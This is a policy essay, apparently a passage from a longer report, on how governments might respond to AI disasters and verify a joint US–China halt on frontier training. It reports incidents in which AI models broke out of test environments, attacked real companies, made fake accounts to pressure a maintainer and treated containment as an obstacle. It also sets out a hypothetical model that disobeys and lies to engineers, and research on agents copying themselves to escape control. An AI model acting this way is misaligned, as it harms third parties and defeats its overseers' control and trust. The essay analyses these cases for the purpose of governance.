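2. Suppose also that the operators had set the system up correctly and that it had made no simple errors, such as misreading a sensor. If that would have prevented the harm, it was an accident disaster.
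3. If the harm would have happened anyway, because the system took steps its developers would have forbidden, it was a misalignment disaster.

Investigators with access to the model could check the second and third answers by rerunning the event with the setup corrected.

### Events that fit more than one kind

Suppose thieves copied a model from its developer's computers, removed its safeguards and used it to attack a bank. The thieves intended the harm, so this was misuse, but the developer's poor security made it possible. If the thieves worked for the rival government, that government would probably not see the attack as a warning about its own models. Officials already worry about this possibility. In June 2026 an unconfirmed press report said the White House had restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models partly because it feared that a China-linked group had gained access to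 one of them, Claude Mythos.

OpenAI's escaped agents are harder to classify. In July 2026 the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their ability. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts a huge library of AI models, to look for information that would raise their scores. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. OpenAI said no customer data had been compromised, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

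Experts disagreed about what to call this. The American news site Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to the word "rogue" because people had directed the models to do the task and given them the tools. Khlaaf blamed a faulty reward and poor understanding of how well test environments contain a model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute replied, in effect, that nobody had misused anything and that "the AI itself was the attacker". Both descriptions fit the facts. The break-in was an accident in that a better-sealed environment would have prevented it, but the models also treated the seal as an obstacle, which suggests misalignment.

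Anthropic had a similar problem, in which the engineering mistake was clearer. Between late July and early September, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Google's Gemini entered three, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026).

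The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, came closest to separating accident from misalignment after an incident in one of its own tests. In July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the test and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario, adding that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, although it often described attacking as harmful when researchers asked it separately.

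Correcting the model's picture of the situation did not stop the attacks, so this looks like misalignment by the third question above. But the institute had run the original test without cyber safeguards and with internet access, so defenders of the technology could still blame the attacks on a badly designed test.

### One blackout, three causes

If an AI system sent commands that shut down the power grid across several American states for four days in winter, and a few hundred people died, the Chinese government would have to decide what to conclude about Chinese AI.

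In one version, an extortion gang uses a model to break into the grid's control systems and demands a ransom. Beijing would infer that its own grid might have the same weaknesses and that Chinese criminals might get hold of a similar model. It would learn almost nothing about whether Chinese models follow instructions. It would probably arrest hackers, limit who could use the strongest models, especially abroad, and tell power companies to repair their software. To distance China from the event, officials could say that American companies sell dangerous tools to anyone who pays, and that hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 without AI agents. If the gang had used a Chinese open-weight model, Washington would blame China, and Beijing would reply that a developer is not responsible for what criminals do with its model.

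In the second version, the power company has put an AI agent in charge of balancing supply and demand, and an engineer has mistakenly connected it to old test data. The agent cuts off whole cities to correct a nonexistent surge in demand. The Chinese government would want to know whether its own grid operators had made similar mistakes, and inspectors could find out within weeks. The remedy would be engineering standards, such as trial periods, limits on the commands an agent can send and a way for staff to take over.

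One precedent is the blackout of August 2003. A software fault left controllers in Ohio unaware that power lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Congress made reliability standards mandatory two years later, and power companies kept using computers to run the grid. Chinese officials could dismiss the event as a foreign problem by blaming a private company for cutting costs and contrasting it with their own state-owned grid companies.

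In the third version, the power company sets everything up correctly and tells the model never to disconnect customers without an engineer's approval. The model disconnects them anyway, because that is the quickest way to meet its stability targets, and falsely tells the engineers that equipment has failed. When investigators rerun the event, the model does the same thing. Beijing has to worry about models that Chinese companies have trained by similar methods. Standards for power companies would not remove the fault, so stopping development is the remedy that fits best. Beijing could still choose a weaker remedy, such as keeping AI agents off the grid while it looked for a better training method.

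A misalignment disaster is also the easiest of the three to mistake for one of the others. Any misaligned model that does harm is using access that somebody gave it, so an official can always call the disaster an accident and say that the engineers should have given the model less access. That criticism would usually be partly true.

In the affected country, the developer would want to blame criminals or the power company, and the power company would want to blame the model. A blackout would look the same for the first few days whether misuse, an accident or misalignment had caused it, and governments might commit themselves to a response before anyone knew which it was.

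Misuse could still lead to a halt if a model were so powerful and so easy to copy that a government decided neither police nor export controls could keep it from criminals. The only way to prevent misuse would then be not to build the model, and to persuade other countries not to build it either. But officials would probably try policing first, and they would have to accept that it had failed before they agreed to a halt.

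### Mythos alarms two governments

Claude Mythos caused alarm before any of the break-ins became public. Anthropic announced in spring 2026 that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and did not offer it to the general public. One Chinese commentary, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, called this the most cautious way to unveil the most dangerous model.

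Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that before Mythos, Washington and Beijing had argued mostly about chip exports. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said shared alarm over Mythos had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had urged the incoming Trump team to pick up the dialogue on AI and found little interest, but he said this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

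Both governments mainly feared that people would misuse Mythos, and they responded with measures suited to misuse. The United States turned to export controls and restricted releases. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that keeping models away from bad actors could divert money and attention from repairing the computer systems those actors would attack. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the American arrangement in practice made approval of frontier models compulsory, although the June executive order calls its review voluntary.

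ChinaTalk also cites a July 7 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were trying to catch up. In June, Z.ai cofounder Jie Tang told Elon Musk that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year.

Each side also suspected the other's motives. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's initiative as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. The Economist's *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports a fear in China that American laboratories use safety concerns to control the technology. It also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, who thinks China's stated concerns are a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". According to people familiar with the two governments'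 2024 talks in Geneva, China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its chip export controls. Each government is therefore likely to take a warning from the other as a bargaining move, even when both are worried about the same thing.

### How China read the American break-ins

Chinese state media presented the Hugging Face incident as a story flattering to China. Leading American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) summed up the incident as an American company attacked by American AI and protected by a Chinese tool.

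*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted an expert who said the incident had exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. Wei (2026) argued in the South China Morning Post article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models are not inherently safer and that countries must cooperate.

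The criticism of American safeguards was partly fair, because the refusals did hinder a defender. But whether a model is open or closed does not explain why OpenAI's models left their test environment. Global Times did not discuss whether a Chinese model would have stayed inside. A model that will analyse attack data for anyone may also help attackers, so GLM-5.2's usefulness in this case is weak evidence of its safety.

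Washington was no more interested in the possibility that both countries' models shared a fault. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, American officials were considering a ban on Chinese models. Almost 200 companies had urged them not to cut off access, according to a Politico report cited by Global Times. The ban would not have protected anyone from the models that had just broken into Hugging Face, because those models were not Chinese.

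Some Chinese researchers were asking whether their own systems could fail in the same way. Will Knight, a reporter who visited China that summer, told WIRED's podcast that the safety of AI agents was a major theme at a June conference in Beijing. Like Americans, researchers there worried about hackers misusing agents and about agents running out of control. A professor at Fudan University was studying whether agents would copy themselves to other computers to escape control, and found that they would with a little encouragement. The professor wanted to work with Americans to prevent this, but a Chinese cybersecurity researcher told Knight that legal restrictions kept American colleagues from collaborating.

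Chinese officials ranked these dangers lower. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown and predicting that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that America would stay ahead. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering" would disrupt global cooperation on AI, and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) repeated the criticism for readers of Russian state media. Amodei made his warning easy to dismiss by asking China to slow down and stay behind in the same essay.

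That weekend China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own essay on AI risks. It does not mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Chen put political security first, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader might cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology.

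Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) concludes that the Chinese debate is about control versus speed, rather than safety versus speed as in America. China wants AI agents and other smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Its internet regulator recognises loss of control as a risk, but Lee thinks the officials and scientists who care most about it have far less power than the security and industrial ministries. If Lee is right, those officials and scientists would have to persuade the ministries before a foreign misalignment disaster could change Chinese policy.

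Reporting from September describes a similar mood among developers and the public. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) reported that Chinese developers dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy. The Ukrainian outlet Dzerkalo Tyzhnia, citing The New York Times, reported that many people in China saw warnings of an AI apocalypse as a Western preoccupation or a trick to hold back Chinese technology.

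Official language changed somewhat in November. The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned of misalignment, saying that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during a rapid self-reinforcing advance and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that one China specialist called this the strongest such language in so authoritative a publication. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. Nothing published so far shows that the American break-ins prompted it. Meanwhile, Zhipu hoped to make its next model "fully self-training".

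### Did any government slow down?

Russia drew the broadest lesson, seeking both stronger safeguards and wider use of AI. Specialists had named October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks. President Vladimir Putin mentioned it in a speech on November 26 and called for human control over AI agents and better protection of critical infrastructure, but without excessive bans, according to the Russian news outlet RBC. The newspaper Kommersant reported that he also warned against letting outsiders "press a button" that stops everything working, and that he wanted Russian models and faster construction of data centres. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that he promised AI in every area of the economy and daily life. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad* (2026) describes a new Russian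 law that puts domestic models under state control.

Britain studied the problem and gave advice. The AI Security Institute published its investigation, and in November the National Cyber Security Centre said attackers using AI were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not doing anything new. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. According to Common Dreams, Theo Bearman, a former British official, had called the Hugging Face break-in "a quintessential warning shot" and wanted regulation of the models that companies use internally.

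| Government | What it did or considered | Its own frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reviews before release, limits on access to the strongest models | Continued |
| China | Limits on foreigners' access to its best models | Continued |
| Russia | Human control of agents, state control of domestic models | Sought to speed it up |
| Britain | Tests, published findings, security advice | No halt |

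President Trump rejected a slowdown. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, and wrote before meeting Xi Jinping that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. The only known halt was by OpenAI itself and lasted a few weeks.

These reactions are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a real disaster, because nobody died and the victims repaired the damage quickly. A government can ignore a break-in at a software company much more easily than hundreds of deaths in a blackout. The developers also disclosed the incidents themselves and described them in some detail, which they might not do if they faced criminal charges. All the models were American, so the incidents cannot show how Washington would respond if a Chinese model escaped.

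The small harm only partly explains these reactions, though. Three Mile Island injured nobody either, yet several foreign governments checked their own reactors. Neither Beijing nor Moscow is known to have ordered its developers to repeat the American tests on their own models, which would have cost very little. The reactions of 2026 suggest that rivals are slow to look for a shared fault, even when checking would cost little. They are much weaker evidence of what a government would do after finding one.

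### Disasters as a reason to build faster

The Russian response illustrates that a disaster might persuade governments and companies to develop AI faster, a possibility that people hoping for a warning shot often overlook. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt, make this argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

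Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would not make a clumsy attempt at taking over that gave people time to shut it down. They argue that any AI disaster people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a weaker system, and that people would draw lessons about weaker systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they had to hurry to build AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed.

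In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers, whom it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its coding agent to carry out most of a hacking campaign. It argued for continuing to develop such models because the abilities used in the attack also make them essential for defence. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument too, since the company used one AI model to investigate an attack by other models.

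Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies would learn much from a disaster. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and could then build a safer spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. A government that accepted retraining as a fix could let development resume with the underlying fault still there.

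The British replay shows how that might happen. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, so a developer could claim that the way to fix a dangerous model is to replace it with a newer one. But the newer models' output also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less often because they detected the test, in which case the result would not carry over to real use.

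Defence against misuse does not always require a more powerful general-purpose model. Power companies can repair old software and keep manual controls, and health ministries can stockpile masks and test sewage for new viruses. A government could spend heavily on all of these and still halt frontier development. Cyber defence is hard to separate from frontier development, because the best tool for finding a weakness is often the same model an attacker would want.

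The argument that better AI is needed for defence is also much stronger after misuse than after misalignment. A government could easily persuade a frightened public that it needs better AI to stop criminals, but would find it harder to argue that it needs better AI because the best system disobeyed, especially if this had happened more than once. Even after misuse, people could lose faith in the argument if new systems kept failing to prevent attacks.

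Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that people had so far met the warning signs with a collective shrug. That no longer describes 2026, when the two governments resumed talks and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for pacing. But they also predicted that each escape attempt would seem like old news by the time of the next, and governments did keep building after several such attempts.

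Their own supplement contains the best counterexample. After the September 11 attacks by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to win a ban on superintelligence, even if a much weaker system caused the disaster. But the officials who wanted to invade Iraq were already in office in 2001, whereas the people asking for a halt to AI in late 2026 were mostly researchers and campaigners, and neither Trump nor Xi was among them.

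## What it takes to turn alarm into a joint halt

Even if an AI disaster frightened Washington and Beijing so badly that each would prefer to stop if the other did, each would still need a reason to believe that the other had stopped. This is the fifth premise behind a halt, and fear alone cannot satisfy it. The two governments would also need an agreement, somewhere to negotiate it and a way to check that both were keeping it.

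### Five conditions from past crises

Comparisons of Chernobyl, the ozone hole, COVID-19 and other crises suggest that governments are most likely to reach an agreement afterwards under five conditions:

1. An institution already exists that has technical experts and can bring the governments together.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The most powerful governments want compatible things.
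5. Somebody has already worked out a solution that governments can adopt quickly.

Chernobyl met all five conditions, at least for the modest goal of getting countries to report accidents. COVID-19 met the first and third, but governments disputed its cause and the United States and China were quarrelling, and the pandemic agreement that followed does not ban any experiments.

The list is only a hypothesis. Such comparisons tend to use famous, well-documented crises that AI policy writers already discuss, and different crises might give a different list. The conditions also overlap, since friendly governments find it easier to agree on a cause. And governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without waiting for a disaster.

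### How governments gave up CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test than Chernobyl because it made governments stop the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies fought regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

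Much of the groundwork already existed. Two months earlier, governments had adopted a treaty on the ozone layer under the United Nations Environment Programme. The treaty didn't require cuts, but it set up a forum where governments could negotiate them. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had begun studying substitutes in the 1970s. In 1986 it said it could sell them within about five years if regulation created a market, and it supported international limits. The Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, then pushed for a strong treaty.

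The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their CFC production by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, governments tightened this to a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Governments have since cut ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent from 1990 levels.

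The case fits the list well, except that the cause was not yet clear. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists had not confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. Research flights over Antarctica confirmed it that same season. Negotiators could act because most of them already accepted the general theory. No theory of how AI systems become dangerous is as widely accepted among governments, so they would probably need clearer evidence about the disaster itself.

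Countries could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators because substitutes existed, whereas nothing can replace a more capable AI model. But the regime Barnett describes would let companies keep running any existing system that was not catastrophically dangerous. Countries would then give up much less by halting, though this would not satisfy a government that wanted the next model for its armed forces.

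CFCs also drift into other countries' air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. A secret AI training run could not be detected this way.

### Preparing for a crisis in advance

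A crisis may be the only realistic opportunity for strong international rules on AI, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. They think enforceable limits are nearly impossible now. The United States prefers to shield its AI industry and can regulate it at home if it changes its mind. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A crisis could leave governments worse off doing nothing than cooperating, and give opponents less time to block an agreement.

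Wilkinson and her colleagues want governments to prepare for that moment. They recommend drafting treaty texts in separate modules, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving national AI safety institutes emergency roles with defined triggers. They also recommend developing ways to shut models down and building private contacts between diplomats and experts.

The cited historical cases are better evidence for new rules than for a halt. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and made banks hold more capital, but banks continued to lend. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, governments strengthened their cybersecurity agencies while companies kept writing software.

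*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a more specific kind of preparation, in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans with a public authority stating what they would do in particular emergencies and what would trigger those actions. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though everybody preferred to cooperate, because each player doubted that the others would pay.

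Washington and Beijing could exchange similar plans. Each might say, for example, that it would suspend its largest training runs for 30 days if a model copied itself out of a laboratory, provided the other government did the same. The plans would not be binding, but each government would have some idea of what to expect in the first days after a disaster. However, a hostile rival could also learn from them which kind of incident to stage to make the other side stop.

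### What each side would have to check

An agreement to stop training would have to start with chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how two governments might locate each other's chips, check what they are used for, and test the resulting models.

Inspectors could begin the first task immediately by visiting each declared data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removed any. They could also check the location of future chips remotely by timing their replies to servers in known places, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could send the replies from another machine.

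Undeclared chips are harder to find. The study recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings, because very few factories make advanced chips. But smuggled chips would be missing from the records, and Barnett points out that governments might refuse to open military data centres. American export controls make counting easier by keeping chips concentrated in fewer countries, but they also encourage China to build a second supply chain that inspectors would have to watch.

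The next task is to check that known chips are not training a large model. The study describes several methods:

- A company could keep a record of every job its chips had run, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results matched. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets, which the study calls "a tall order".
- Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allow only a narrow connection between each group and the outside. The connection would carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data needed for training across groups. This probably requires only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.
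- A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip could record or restrict what the chip did. The study, written in late 2024, estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Inspectors would have to show that any computing they could not account for was too little for a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre had 100,000 chips and inspectors could account for 95 percent of a month's computing. The remaining 5 percent would equal 5,000 chips running all month. That might be acceptable at one site, but a government could combine the unexplained computing from twenty such sites.

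For the third task, each government would want to test the other's models while keeping its own from being stolen. Some chips already have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, but it may not withstand an attack by a determined state. Even with perfect security, tests cannot yet establish many of the properties that matter.

The study concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they allowed enough access. Most of the less intrusive technology would take years to develop, so after a disaster governments would have to rely mainly on inspectors walking through buildings and interviewing staff. Beijing might find this more acceptable than it sounds, because an inspector can count chips or examine a cable without learning anything about a model's weights.

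### When the disaster comes too late

Frightened governments might no longer be able to verify a halt that they could have verified a few years earlier. Barnett lists the ways this could happen and rates how easily governments could undo each. Refusals to admit inspectors are reversible, the spread of chips to untracked owners is difficult to reverse, and better training methods are almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget them.

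Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, and estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. Two years later, a developer could train it in the same time with about 11,000 chips at the lower rate, or with 28 at the higher rate, too few for any inspector to find. Because the range is so wide, nobody can say when the opportunity for a halt will close, as Barnett acknowledges. A halt lasting more than a few months would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well as training, and governments would find research much harder to monitor.

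The disaster might come from a model that was already too dangerous to keep. Deleting it would not reassure a rival, because nobody can prove that no copies remain, and the weights of even the largest openly available models fit on a portable drive. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. If the model could do AI research, a government could secretly use a copy to keep improving AI during the halt. Governments would then have to monitor even small groups of chips.

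As a last resort, governments could switch off their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Checking that a chip has no power is far easier than checking what a running chip is doing, so a complete shutdown at known sites would be easier to verify than a partial limit. But it would also cut off everyone who relied on those chips for existing AI services.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

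The two governments have started building the simplest part of this system. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to open the channel for reporting incidents. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an earlier proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security.

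The incident channel still lacked publicly known rules in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. International health rules, by contrast, require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency.

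Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety but gave few details. Neither report describes a limit on AI training.

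The presidents still wanted very different things. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its risks together. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

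### The White House Accord and the calls for pacing

The main American safety agreement of 2026 does not bind foreign companies or slow anyone down. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising four layers of safety controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary but leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

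The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and it gives the government no power to stop a training run. In Gan's illustrative model of the race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent. A shared rule on research speed would lower that chance far more, even without the extra safety work.

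People inside the AI laboratories have asked for more than the accord provides. Anthropic has called for a coordinated way to pause, and employees have petitioned for pacing. Politicians therefore have support for a common limit from part of the industry it would restrict, which ozone negotiators did not have in 1974.

Governments may find a limit on the pace of AI development easier to accept than a halt, but it would be harder to verify. A laboratory uses the same chips to improve its models, study their safety and serve customers, so inspectors would have to tell these uses apart and agree on what counts as an improvement. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be simpler to check.

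Gan suggests another way to slow the race, in which every laboratory immediately publishes what it learns about making models more capable. No laboratory could then get ahead, so each would have less reason to hurry. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep their most valuable methods secret. If only American companies published, their Chinese competitors would benefit without sharing anything in return.

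### Which joint response is within reach

| Response | What both governments would have to accept | Can they check it now? | Prospect after a serious disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Admitting failures to a rival | Only partly | Likely |
| Shared inspection | Foreign experts at the accident site or in data centres | Yes, with access | Possible for the accident, less likely for data centres |
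| A limit on the largest training runs | Continuing checks on chips and their use | Roughly, at declared sites | Possible if both blame the technology |
| A full halt | An end to frontier training and some research | Not for long | Unlikely |

Notification is the most likely response because the governments have already agreed on a channel and would give up little by using it. A disaster could give them the incentive to settle the missing rules within months, as Chernobyl did for nuclear accidents.

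A joint investigation of the accident would be the natural next step, especially if the harm had reached both countries. The country where the accident happened could let foreign experts examine logs and watch a rerun without opening all its data centres. Routine inspections would require much more trust, because American and Chinese officials would each worry about showing the other side's inspectors where their best chips were.

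The two governments would agree to limit training only after a disaster that both blamed on the technology, and probably only if their own tests could reproduce it. They could start by stopping all training at their largest declared data centres for 30 days. Inspectors could watch those sites while companies continued to serve customers from other sites. Hidden chips would matter less than in a long halt, because anyone who used them to cheat could gain only a month. The moratorium would also give both governments time to find out what had gone wrong.

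Extending a halt would be much harder. Secret work would become more valuable each month, and as training methods improved, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Companies and investors would press for an end date. To keep a halt going for years, the two governments would need tamper-resistant hardware, a data centre they both trusted and some way to monitor research. These would take years to develop, and none of the agreements the governments announced in 2026 commits them to starting.
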